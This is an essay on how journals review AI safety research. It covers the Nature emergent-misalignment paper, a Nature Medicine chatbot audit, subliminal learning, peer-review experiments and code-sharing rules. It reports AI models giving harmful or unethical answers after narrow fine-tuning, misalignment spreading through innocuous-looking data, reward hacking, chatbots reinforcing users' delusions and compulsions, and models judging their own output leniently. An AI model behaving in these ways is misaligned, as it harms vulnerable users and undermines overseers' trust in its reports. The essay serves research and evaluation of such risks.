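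The refusal to run a human study is harder to defend. The authors argued that the exact size of the effect is not that important, since a model that tells users to kill themselves is a serious problem even if it does so only a few percent of the time. That is a good argument that the effect exists and matters, and a rise from 0% to 20% is very unlikely to come from judging errors. But the paper also concludes that the effect is stronger in more capable models, and that comparison depends on the size. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad yet uneven across questions, so an average over eight questions depends quite a lot on which eight they are. Having a few people score a few hundred answers would have taken little work.

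The effect and the work that the *Nature* paper presents as new both predate the referees' reports, so the referees can't be credited with prompting either. The team presented an earlier paper on the effect, which had passed conference review, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. The work presented as new covers number sequences, training dynamics and base models, and the referees' first reports already discuss all three.

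### The name and the title

Scientists who study complex systems use "emergence" in a technical sense, and Referee 2 thought the authors were borrowing the word for hype. The referee suggested "narrow-to-wide misalignment" instead. The authors first replied that other papers already used their term, so changing it would be impractical. Referee 2 found this a poor reason and told them not to make *Nature* "complicit in this confusion".

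In the second round, the authors gave a proper argument for the word "emergent", which is now in the published supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. Their argument is that machine-learning researchers commonly call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, and emergent misalignment is strong in GPT-4.1, weaker in GPT-4o and almost absent from GPT-4o-mini. Referee 2 still had a reasonable case, even by that definition, because the paper itself cites follow-up work that found the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. The effect looks more like something that grows with size than something small models lack, and the authors admit in the supplement that it is difficult to show that weak models are incapable of it.

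The conference paper was called *Emergent misalignment: narrow finetuning can produce broadly misaligned LLMs*. The *Nature* title drops the disputed term and is close to the referee's suggestion, although the term remains in the abstract and throughout the text. The file doesn't record who wanted the new title. The authors were also rewriting the paper for a broader audience and to fit *Nature*'s format, so the change may have had nothing to do with the referee.

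### Expertise in a field a few months old

Referee 2's main objection in the second round was that the result should not have surprised anyone. Arditi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If so, narrow training could plausibly switch off refusal everywhere.

The authors replied that this confuses jailbreaking with emergent misalignment. A jailbroken model complies with harmful requests, while an emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers to harmless requests and usually still refuses openly harmful ones. They had tested the difference by fine-tuning other models to stop refusing, and those models did not show the broad misalignment. The authors are right, and the distinction has held up. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeats it in its survey of the field. Strangely,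 Referee 2's first report had listed the difference from jailbreaking among the paper's key findings.

*Nature*'s Referee 2 asked competent questions about mitigation, the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves inside a model, and the connection with unlearning, which is research on making models forget things. The authors replied that discussing unlearning would add more speculation than clarity. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* also lists later papers on all three topics.

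Referee 2 also pointed out that a real company's training data would probably contain only a small share of bad examples, and complained that the authors had not tested such a mixture. The authors' first reply had included figures from a follow-up paper by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI. When Wang's team mixed good and bad examples, it took 75% bad examples to produce emergent misalignment with insecure code, but only 25% with bad medical advice. The published paper gives only the 75% figure. The 25% figure is more relevant to anyone fine-tuning a medical chatbot, but they would have to read the peer review file or Wang's paper to find it.

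When the referees wrote their first reports, the effect had been public for a few months at most, and the people who knew most about it were the authors and the teams doing follow-up work. An editor could hardly have found a disinterested specialist. Referee 1, who seems from the literature cited to come from alignment research, saw at once why the result mattered but accepted the automated judge with little objection. Referee 2 argued from neighbouring subjects, which led to the mistake about refusal but also to most of the demands for better evidence. Referee 1, but not Referee 2, was satisfied with the authors' reply explaining how their effect differs from goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that worked in training but isn't the one its developers intended.

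### How the editor decided

Referee 2's second report ended with four conditions: a clear comparison with earlier work, an end to the misuse of "emergent", a rigorous analysis of the mechanism, and defences. The authors partly met the first. They kept the word "emergent", wrote that research on large models rarely if ever includes a rigorous analysis of mechanisms, and added a paragraph about other people's defences. The file contains no third round of reports, and *Nature* accepted the paper. So the editor sided with Referee 1 and the authors on most of what Referee 2 had asked for.

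Only one of the editor's decisions is visible, through the authors' own account. They write that the editor told them they could cite the follow-up papers instead of repeating the experiments in other fields. This was sensible, because several teams had already posted such experiments, with misalignment rates of up to 40% after training on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Doing them again would have taken months and added very little information.

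The drawback, as Referee 2 complained, is that the claim of generality now depends largely on preprints that no referee had approved. The published paper attributes these to "other researchers", but Betley and Owain Evans, the *Nature* paper's senior author, co-wrote two of the four it describes at that point. The other two, by Turner and colleagues and by the OpenAI team, are enough to support the claim, so the error matters little.

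Nobody seems to have checked how the authors used this literature. In their first reply, they write that in Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a good score) "does not induce broad misalignment". A few pages later, they cite the same team as having found "a form of emergent misalignment" from reward hacking, and tell Referee 2 that this settles the question of practical relevance. Referee 2's second report doesn't mention the contradiction.

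The demand for a mechanism was also hard to meet because outsiders can't examine the inside of GPT-4o, which no editor could change. OpenAI could examine its own models, and Wang's team identified internal features that drive the effect, including one it named "toxic persona". When a model is closed, its developer may be the only one able to supply the explanation that referees ask of outside researchers.

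### Whether anyone ran the code

In the first round, Referee 2 said the code was well documented and appeared complete, and added, "We have not tried to run the code." Referee 3 found clear instructions and all the training datasets. In the second round, Referee 3 wrote, "Code is available and runs".

That is more than many papers get, but it doesn't mean that a referee reproduced the result. None reports having fine-tuned a model or obtained a figure near 20%. Doing so for GPT-4o would have required training it through OpenAI's service. Posting the preprint early, in February 2025, did more to show that the finding is reproducible than the referees did, because teams who read it found the same effect in other models.

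### A chatbot audit at Nature Medicine

The editor at *Nature Medicine* insisted on the human check that Betley and colleagues never ran, for another paper, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. The journal published it on 7 August 2026, according to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* in Becker's Behavioral Health. In the audit, one AI model plays a person with a vulnerability, such as psychosis or depression, and an aim, such as getting approval for something risky. It talks to a chatbot for up to ten turns, and another model scores the replies for risk. The team ran 810 of these conversations with nine chatbots and found worrying behaviour in most of them.

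In the February preprint of *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) called the reliability and validity of their automated judge excellent. They had compared it with a second AI judge and one psychiatrist, the paper's lead author. Two of the three referees asked for more human validation, and the editor told the authors to involve several experts.

They recruited 27 doctors, who gave 491 ratings. The judge's scores correlated with a doctor's at 0.49, and two doctors rating the same exchange correlated at only 0.41. These are modest numbers, but they are better for the judge than they look. If the doctors' disagreements are random noise, a single doctor's ratings correlate with the doctors' shared view at

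$$\sqrt{0.41} \approx 0.64$$

and the judge's correlate with it at 0.49 / 0.64, or about 0.77. On that assumption the judge is a better guide to what doctors think than one doctor is.

These doctors may not have had the right expertise. Only 11 disclosed a specialty, of whom nine were family or general doctors and one was an anaesthetist. The audit looks for subtle harms, such as reassuring someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder in a way that feeds the compulsion. Referee 1 noted that people who don't know the psychology of the disorder typically give this kind of reassurance, though the instructions did tell the doctors to watch for it. The authors then changed "clinically informed" to "clinically validated" throughout the manuscript, which is slightly stronger than the evidence supports. Referee 3 asked in the second round for more detail on the experts' backgrounds.

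Referee 2 made the best criticism. The paper claimed that chatbot and user drive each other into a loop, but its data were equally consistent with a chatbot that escalates whatever the user does. The referee gave the authors the option of softening the wording, but they ran an experiment instead. In 518 conversations they found the first seriously worrying reply and tested what happened if they changed either that reply or the user's message just before it. A calmer user message made the chatbot's reply much less worrying. A safer reply lowered the scores of the chatbot's next five replies by about 0.4 to 0.7 points on a ten-point scale. The University of Oxford now presents the second result as one of the study's main findings, but the preprint had no comparable result.

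Referee 2 also asked whether models are lenient when they judge their own conversations. Each of the four models the authors tested rated its own conversations as less worrying than the other three did, by 0.9 points on average. This doesn't affect the audit, because its main judges were not among the nine chatbots. But Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers from fine-tuned copies of itself. If GPT-4o was lenient in the same way, the true rate of misalignment was above 20%, so their conclusion still holds.

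Review went more smoothly here than at *Nature*, and the choice of referees probably helped. Referee 1, a specialist in digital therapy, said the technical parts were beyond their expertise and kept to clinical questions. They noted, for example, that validating a patient's feelings is part of good therapy for psychosis but becomes harmful when it turns into endorsing a delusion. The authors added a passage separating outright failures from behaviour whose harm depends on context. Referee 2 handled the methods, whereas both of *Nature*'s referees on emergent misalignment judged the same technical questions by different standards.

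None of the referees mentioned the affiliations of Matthew Nour, the corresponding author, who lists both Microsoft AI and Oxford. The preprint names Microsoft's Copilot among the chatbots people turn to for emotional support, but the nine in the audit came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta.

### A paper with Anthropic authors

Anthropic staff have also contributed to a safety paper in *Nature*. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it. A "teacher" model that prefers owls writes sequences of numbers, a "student" model trains on them, and the student comes to prefer owls. Misalignment can spread the same way. *Scientific American* reports that students of misaligned teachers gave unethical and dangerous answers even after the researchers filtered out numbers with known bad associations,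 such as 666 and 911.

The two lead authors were in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and a third author, Samuel Marks, worked at the company. The other five came from outside it, and three of them had also worked on the emergent misalignment paper. The experiments included GPT-4.1, a competitor's model. Like the emergent misalignment paper, this is a study of how models learn, which is very different from a developer submitting the safety tests of its own new model to a journal, as DeepSeek did.

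*Nature* published the paper in 2026. According to Nature Asia, the authors acknowledge that the traits they chose were simplistic and that it is still unclear how the data carry them. Referee 2 had made much the same complaints about the emergent misalignment paper, which *Nature* also published despite them.

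## Experiments on what peer review catches and changes

DeepSeek added a whole safety report to its paper during review, whereas the emergent misalignment paper kept its conclusions and its referees still disagreed at the end. Two papers can't show which outcome is more typical, but researchers have been running experiments on peer review since the 1990s, and the results give some idea of how much to expect from it. Most of this work concerns medical journals, and much of the rest concerns machine-learning conferences. None of it used a safety evaluation of a frontier model, so applying the results to one involves some guesswork.

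### Errors planted on purpose

The most direct way to learn what reviewers notice is to put mistakes into a manuscript and count how many they report. Godlee and colleagues did this in 1998 at a general medical journal. They took a paper the journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 returned a report. On average, reviewers commented on two of the eight weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed this number.

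*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*. Each reviewer got the same three test papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often caught biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper had little effect. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten trials, reached much the same conclusion about training in general.

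These counts may understate what referees can do if reviewers stop looking once they have found enough to reject a paper, but that can't explain much of the *BMJ* result. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, a reviewer who had unknowingly taken part in a *BMJ* experiment described listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more if the editors wanted them. Stopping there was sensible, since an editor needs only one fatal flaw to reject a paper. But the reviewers in Schroter's trial who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, and they found fewer errors than those who recommended it.

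Rejection also has different consequences for a safety evaluation than for a clinical trial. If a medical journal rejects a bad trial report, doctors may never hear of the result, but a developer's system card stays on the company's website and people keep using the model even after a journal rejects the safety paper. Reviewers need to find only one fatal flaw to protect the journal, but people who rely on the system card would want to know about all of them.

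Detection rates are probably similarly low in AI safety, and may be even lower. Biased randomisation is a textbook error that medical referees learn to look for, yet fewer than 40% of the reviewers who didn't reject Schroter's papers noticed it. Safety testing is too new to have many textbook errors, so a referee could easily miss a mistake such as comparing attacks that got very different numbers of tries. The one relevant figure from machine learning comes from *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), which cites an experiment at a major conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted. Those flaws may have been unusually subtle, and a single experiment is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to think that reviewers in this field are more alert than medical referees.

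Simple inconsistencies also get through peer review. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* summarises an editorial that mentions a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. Given that result, the sentences in DeepSeek's supplement that contradict its own results seem fairly ordinary.

Reviewers also examine some results more closely than others. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), from the European Association of Science Editors, describes a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals assessed a paper that had two versions, identical except that one reported a positive finding and the other reported no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and rated its methods lower.

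It is hard to say what overall effect this bias would have in AI safety. A finding that a model gives novices no meaningful help with a biological weapon is a no-difference result, so referees might well read it more strictly than usual, which would be welcome. They might be less strict with a positive finding, such as that a new filter stops jailbreaks, or with a startling discovery about how models misbehave.

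The reviewers in these trials could only read the manuscript, because nobody can rerun a clinical trial from one. An important difference is that a referee of an AI paper can often try a few prompts on the model, or run the code if the authors supply it. Referees seldom repeat an experiment, but planted-error trials can't measure how much they would find if they did.

### Two committees for the same paper

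The organisers of NeurIPS have twice sent a tenth of the conference's submissions to two separate committees and compared the decisions. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) looked back at the first experiment, which they ran as programme chairs in 2014. The committees disagreed on 43 (25.9%) of the 166 papers that both reviewed. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but they agreed on accepting only 22.

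*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) repeated the 2014 experiment at NeurIPS 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Two committees accepting the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35%. One committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, as in 2014. In *The Review Lottery* (2026), two simulated three-person committees disagreed at almost exactly the 2021 rate.

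Many of these papers were borderline. When Beygelzimer and colleagues discounted cases where the senior reviewer had marked the decision as one that could go either way, disagreement fell to 16.0%. Very few of the disputes seem to have been about a definite mistake. Four papers that one committee had accepted were eventually rejected for a fatal flaw, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Most of the other disputes were presumably about how good or interesting the paper was.

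Cortes and Lawrence had reached a similar view by splitting each reviewer's score into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is reviewer *j*'s score for paper *i*, $f_i$ is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, $b_j$ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The estimated variances were 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for generosity and 1.27 for personal opinion. After correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

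By this standard, the disagreement over the emergent misalignment paper was not unusual. At NeurIPS 2021, disagreement got relatively worse as selection got tighter. The two committees picked 29 and 25 papers for the conference's most prominent slots, about 3% of the total, and agreed on three. *Nature* is also very selective, and it selects for more than soundness, so a rejection there is very weak evidence that a safety paper is wrong.

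The experiments are less informative about whether a safety claim is true, because two committees can agree and both be mistaken. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of committees that choose papers by counting references, which would be perfectly consistent but useless. They also used later citations as a sign of whether reviewers had judged papers correctly. Scores had no relation to citations among accepted papers, but among the rejected papers they could trace to other outlets, those with lower scores got fewer citations. They conclude that reviewing at the 2014 conference was good at identifying weak papers but not strong ones.

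That would be encouraging for AI safety, where keeping out bad evidence matters more than identifying the best paper. But citations measure influence, and a badly designed safety test can still be cited widely.

The closest thing to a safety check in either experiment was the ethics flag, which NeurIPS reviewers could use to send a paper to specialist ethics reviewers. In 2021 one committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one paper, so the flags were not purely random, but each committee still missed most of the papers the other flagged. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about which papers to flag. Reviewers of frontier safety work could have the same problem, since there is no agreed standard for when a weakness in a dangerous-capability evaluation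 is serious enough to hold up a paper.

### Preprints and their journal versions

Planting errors in a manuscript shows which ones referees notice, but not whether the paper changes, because authors can ignore referees' comments. Comparing a preprint with its journal version shows what changed.

In *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022) compared 184 biomedical preprints with the published articles. A main conclusion in the abstract changed substantially in 17.2% of the papers on COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others. The new conclusion contradicted the old one in only one paper. More than half of the abstracts had smaller changes that adjusted, strengthened or softened a conclusion. Over three quarters of the papers kept the same figures and tables or only rearranged them, while about 23% gained or lost significant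 content.

The emergent misalignment paper, which gained a new title and extra controls but kept its main finding, therefore looks typical. R1 belongs to the minority that changed a great deal. A biomedical preprint normally contains the evidence for its main claims from the start, but DeepSeek's preprint contained no evidence on safety, so its referees had much more to ask for. The 7.2% figure therefore does not show that review rarely matters for safety disclosures.

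The sample also favours papers that passed review easily. Brierley and colleagues included only preprints that a journal had published by the end of April 2020, which were 4.0% of the COVID-19 preprints and 3.0% of the rest at that point. This excluded papers that needed a year of new experiments and papers that every journal rejected. On the other hand, some of the changes they counted may not have been prompted by referees, since authors also correct their own mistakes and respond to public comments.

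Carneiro, Queiroz and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles*, measured how completely papers described their work. Evaluators went through a checklist for one result in each paper, asking, for example, whether the researchers had randomised their animals and which statistical test they had used. Across 56 papers, the average score rose from 67.6% in the preprint to 72.3% in the journal version, but the score fell in 15 of them (27%). Papers that took longer to reach a journal did not improve more, and neither did those in more prestigious journals.

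The clearest improvement was in conflict-of-interest statements, which 46% of the preprints and 84% of the journal versions included. Journals typically require these statements at submission, so little of this improvement is due to referees. Without that item, the average gain was 3.3 points.

This is modest, but it suggests an easy way to improve safety papers. A journal could refuse to consider any paper that didn't state the model version, the number of attempts per prompt, and whether an external filter was on. This would probably work better than hoping that referees ask for the information. In two trials that Cochrane reviewed, emails reminding referees to check the items on a reporting checklist made little or no difference to what the papers reported. Adding a methods expert to the referees may help more. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* describes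 a randomised trial in which doing so improved the final papers, while suggesting reporting guidelines to the referees had no significant effect. For a safety evaluation, the equivalent would be a specialist in measuring model behaviour, alongside the biologist or the security researcher.

In Brierley's sample, only 20.6% of the non-COVID papers made more data available on publication, and 2.1% made less. Data availability was still limited for 38% of all the papers. Biomedical researchers often have to protect patients' privacy, while AI developers have reason to withhold trade secrets and dangerous prompts, but neither group has a strong incentive to share data that the journal doesn't require.

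### AI help for overworked referees

Good referees are scarce, especially in AI. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received 11,603 submissions for 2025, 61% more than the year before, and assigned each an average of four reviewers. Authors complain of short, vague reviews that call a paper "not novel" without explaining why.

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested a remedy at that conference. The team built a system of five language-model components, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that read a paper and a human's review of it and then sent the reviewer private suggestions. A suggestion might be to make a vague criticism specific, or to look at a passage that already answered the reviewer's question. Processing each review took about a minute and cost around 50 cents. The team chose at random which reviews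 would get feedback, and 18,946 did.

Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Those who revised added 80 words on average. Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised review in 89% of them. This probably overstates the improvement, because the team drew the pairs from reviewers who adopted most of the suggestions, and it cites evidence that people who judge reviews tend to favour longer ones. Authors wrote slightly longer replies when their reviewers had been selected for feedback. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

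The feedback made many reviews clearer. The experiment did not test whether it made them more accurate, because the team designed the system to improve comments a reviewer had already made, not to raise new ones. If a reviewer had missed a fatal flaw in a safety test, the system would have helped them word their other comments but would not have pointed out the flaw.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Human reviewers in the medical trials caught between a quarter and a third. The papers and errors were different, so the comparison is loose, but the best system's lead is large. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so some systems may have caught more errors because they raised more objections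 overall.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran twelve AI review systems on clean copies of papers as well as on copies with errors. They inserted 357 errors into 30 recent preprints, half of them in machine learning. Their own system, Skepthical, looks up the papers that a manuscript cites, checks its mathematics with algebra software and runs code to test its numbers, a combination of checks that few human referees perform.

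Results are much worse when an AI writes a whole review. In *ProReviewer* (2026), systems reviewed 115 papers, each with one finding, result or conclusion altered, and the experimenters counted an error as caught only if the review listed it among the paper's weaknesses. The best system caught 27%, and three others that relied on prompting a larger model caught between 15% and 21%. The best system sometimes identified the error in its working notes but left it out of the review. These models were weaker than the ones Litvak tested, but the task also affects the results. *FLAWS* (2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws when asked to review a paper but did better when asked specifically for errors. *FLAWS* therefore proposes that AI should highlight possible errors and human referees should verify them.

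Reviewers were using AI well before anyone had settled how they should. Thakkar and colleagues cite an estimate that 10.6% of reviewers at ICLR 2024 used language models to help draft their reviews, and the share is very likely higher now. Another major conference, ICML, ran a randomised experiment on its AI policies in 2026 and surveyed reviewers and chairs about what they wanted. A ban would be hard to enforce. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* describes research in which detection software frequently classed human-written reviews as AI-written when the reviewer had used AI only to polish the language. At a major conference, even a low error rate would mean hundreds of false accusations.

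The main objection to AI assistance is its effect on the referee. The same study cites research that found a trade-off between speed and critical thinking, and that reviewers worried about fairness and accountability. A referee with six papers to review and a plausible AI draft of each review may never read the papers properly, and an editor would have trouble telling. Safety papers raise a further problem, because many of the best models come from the companies whose claims the referee is judging. The chatbot audit in *Nature Medicine* found that models judged their own conversations leniently, so they may not be neutral about their makers' safety tests either.

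On balance, the case for using AI to check for errors is strong if a person follows up on what it finds. But a developer can run the same check on a system card the day before release. If AI becomes the best way to catch mistakes in the text, journal review will lose part of its advantage over self-publication.

### What more referees can add

Most journal papers have two or three referees, but DeepSeek-R1 had eight. If each referee independently notices a given flaw with probability *p*, all *n* of them miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that at least one notices is therefore

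$$1-(1-p)^n$$

In the first paper of the *BMJ* trial, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, so *p* is about 0.29. The table also gives results from Godlee's trial and from the conference experiment in which one of 79 reviews found the flaw.

| Source of *p* | *p* | Two referees | Eight referees |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BMJ* trial, first paper | 0.29 | 49% | 93% |
| Godlee's trial | 0.25 | 44% | 90% |
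| Machine-learning conference | 0.013 | 2.5% | 10% |

Based on the medical figures, two referees have an even chance of catching the flaw, and eight are nearly certain to catch it. Eight referees would still miss it nine times out of ten based on the machine-learning figure.

The 93% estimate is too high because some flaws are easier to see than others. Suppose 80% of referees would notice each of three obvious errors, but only 3% would notice each of the other six. The average detection rate is still 0.29. Eight referees will almost certainly catch the three obvious errors but have only a 22% chance of catching each of the others. Between them they would find about 4.3 errors, whereas the simple formula predicts 8.4. Referees with different expertise can narrow this gap, since someone who builds jailbreaks may easily see a flaw that is obscure to a biologist. Referees who all rely on the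 same AI model will widen it because they will tend to miss the same errors. Litvak's systems were only partly correlated in the errors they found, and pooling their results raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. This is the more serious problem for safety evaluations. Let *q* be the chance that the material the referees receive would reveal the flaw to someone who looked closely enough. The chance of catching it is then

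$$q\,[1-(1-p)^n]$$

which can never be higher than *q*, however many referees the editor finds. Suppose that a developer reports a 94% refusal rate on HarmBench, and that its automatic judge has counted hundreds of garbled but harmful answers as refusals. Anyone who read the answers would see the mistake. If the developer supplies only the score, *q* is zero, and eight referees have the same chance of finding the mistake as one.

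A good referee who knows what a complete evaluation would contain may still notice that the answers are missing and ask for them. Getting them then depends on the editor insisting and the developer being willing to provide them.

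## Code and data rules when developers publish in journals

An editor who wants missing information from a developer can cite the journal's rules on code and data. The rules look strict, but editors can make exceptions, and *Nature* made generous ones for Google between 2020 and 2024. Four papers from those years cover a breast-screening system, a medical language model, a model of protein structure and a watermark for AI-written text. All four are old for this field, and none is a safety evaluation of a frontier model, although the watermark is a safeguard on one. They are useful precedents, however, for how much a developer can withhold and still publish in a leading journal.

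### The written rules

*Science* has the simpler rule. According to *Leveraging metrics to drive data sharing at the Science journals* (2025), every paper must have a data availability statement, and all data and code must be in the paper or in a permanent public repository. The editors make exceptions for reasons such as security and personal privacy. Since 2019, authors in the life sciences have also had to complete a checklist on their materials, design and analysis, according to STM's *Driving data sharing at the Science family journals*.

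*Nature*'s rule gives its editors more discretion. Skipper, the editor-in-chief, described it in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) as a policy to make data, materials and code available "upon reasonable request". She said the journal accepts that some data and code will not be open, and that editors weigh many factors, including biosecurity and ethics.

Springer Nature's *Our Code Policy* requires any research article whose conclusions depend on new code to include a statement of what code is available, where, and on what terms. The publisher only "strongly" encourages authors to make the code public, so a statement that the code is unavailable can apparently meet the requirement. But under the same policy, submitting a paper implies that the authors will make all relevant new code freely available to any researcher who wants it, unless this would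 breach participants' confidentiality. These two passages are hard to reconcile, so a developer can cite the policy to defend withholding code and a critic can cite it to argue for release.

Referees formally have firmer rights. They may ask for code whenever they need it to evaluate a manuscript, and the page lists the *Nature* journals among those that require authors to submit code for peer review. Springer Nature's *Research data policy* gives referees the same right to data and makes public deposit compulsory for some types. Code review is fairly recent. Scientifically Sound's *Preparing computer code for peer-review* (2019) traces it to a 2018 *Nature* editorial, which told editors to ask for a code review, case by case, when code was central to a paper's findings.

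Neither journal includes commercial secrecy among its examples of acceptable exceptions. The code policy applies to "computer programming code, software programs, macros etc", but doesn't mention a model's trained weights. This omission is harmless for most science, but without the weights or some other access to an AI model, nobody can reproduce any of its answers, even with all of the code.

### Checking, rerunning and rebuilding

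People use "reproducibility" for several different abilities. Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues write in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* that science depends on independent researchers being able to scrutinise a study's results, reproduce them with the study's materials, and build on them. With AI models, it helps to sort these abilities by what an outsider would need for each.

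Checking the reasoning requires the test questions, the model's answers and the scoring method. Someone who has these can find a biased judge or a wrong percentage without using the model. Rerunning the test requires access to the same version of the model, but not knowledge of how the developer trained it. Rebuilding the model by training a new one from the description requires the training code, the data, the settings and often a lot of hardware. For instance, anyone can rerun DeepSeek-R1's tests because its weights are open, but an exact rebuild is impossible without its undisclosed training data.

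### The breast-screening model

In January 2020, a Google Health team led by Scott McKinney reported in *Nature* on an AI system that screens mammograms for breast cancer. The team claimed that the system outperformed radiologists in some settings and also worked on populations outside its training data. They released neither the trained model nor the code. They disclosed that the images came from two large datasets used under licence. They wrote that the training code depended too heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware to release, but that their written description was detailed enough for others to replicate the work with ordinary software.

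Haibe-Kains and colleagues found that the description was incomplete. For each of the system's three neural networks, they looked for six basic training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far a network adjusts at each step of training. Two of the 18 entries did not apply. Of the remaining 16, eight were missing and one was unclear. The description also lacked the settings for the random alterations made to images during training, which can considerably affect how well a model performs.

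Outsiders could therefore read the paper but do almost nothing else with it. The critics, whose objection *Nature* published in October 2020, concluded that it amounted to the promotion of a closed technology. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes Haibe-Kains telling the press that it was a very exciting study "that has nothing to do with science", though he also said that his complaint was about a trend of several years and not this study in particular.

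In *Reply to: Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, McKinney, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2020) answered that releasing medical data widely changes the balance of risks and benefits for patients, and that hospitals rarely make medical images public. They said nobody had settled who is liable when medical AI goes wrong, so unrestricted access could put patients, doctors and developers at risk. They also cited growing evidence that attackers can extract information about the training data from a model's weights. The team also published an addendum to the original paper with further details of its methods.

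These are fair reasons for withholding images, and perhaps weights, but much weaker reasons for withholding training code, which contains no patient data. Haibe-Kains and colleagues had already argued that privacy should not distract from the duty to release code, and that Google could have released the code and documentation even if its internal tools were the obstacle.

They also sensibly proposed that, if the images had to stay private, the team could publish the model's prediction and the correct label for each case and let a few highly trained independent investigators examine the images. A statistician could recompute the system's error rates from the predictions and labels without seeing the mammograms.

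The dispute did little to change habits in the field. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a review of 371 studies, found that 82.5% gave no access to their code. Of the studies from 2017 to 2023, 15.8% shared at least some code, and the review's totals imply 19% for later studies.

### Med-PaLM

Google built Med-PaLM by adapting its language model PaLM to answer medical questions. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) described it in *Nature* in July 2023. The paper reports separate results for two models. Flan-PaLM, a general-purpose model, correctly answered 67.6% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, over 17 percentage points above the previous record. But clinicians found its longer answers to patients' questions unreliable, so the team used 65 clinician-approved examples to adapt it into Med-PaLM.

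Nine clinicians then rated answers to 140 questions without knowing whether they came from a model or from other clinicians:

| Clinicians' judgement | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Omits important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Contains wrong or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |

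The second row is close to a safety claim because it suggests that following Med-PaLM's advice is about as risky as following a doctor's, but the evidence is weak. With 140 questions, each figure represents about eight answers and has a sampling margin of roughly four points either way. Only one clinician rated each answer, which the team acknowledges as a limitation. The last row is also hard to reconcile with the second, since Med-PaLM gave wrong or inappropriate content 13 times as often as clinicians did. The raters may have thought most of these errors too small to hurt anyone, or some may have missed the harm. An outsider would have to read the answers to find out.

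Google released the questions but not the model. Six of the benchmark's seven question sets were already public, and the team published the seventh, 3,173 health questions that people commonly search for online, as a supplementary file. The data statement lists only this benchmark, not the individual ratings or the full set of 140 answers, although the paper prints some examples. The supplement also includes a model card, so here the developer's own form of disclosure went through journal review as part of the paper.

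The team said it was withholding the code and weights because of "the safety implications of unmonitored use" in medicine. It offered to work with researchers, regulators and others on safe uses, and noted that it had documented its methods and that Google had released several related models. This appears to have satisfied *Nature*. It helped that the paper's contribution was partly the benchmark, which other researchers could use to test their own models. But they could not check the 5.9% figure, because nobody outside Google could query Med-PaLM without the company's cooperation.

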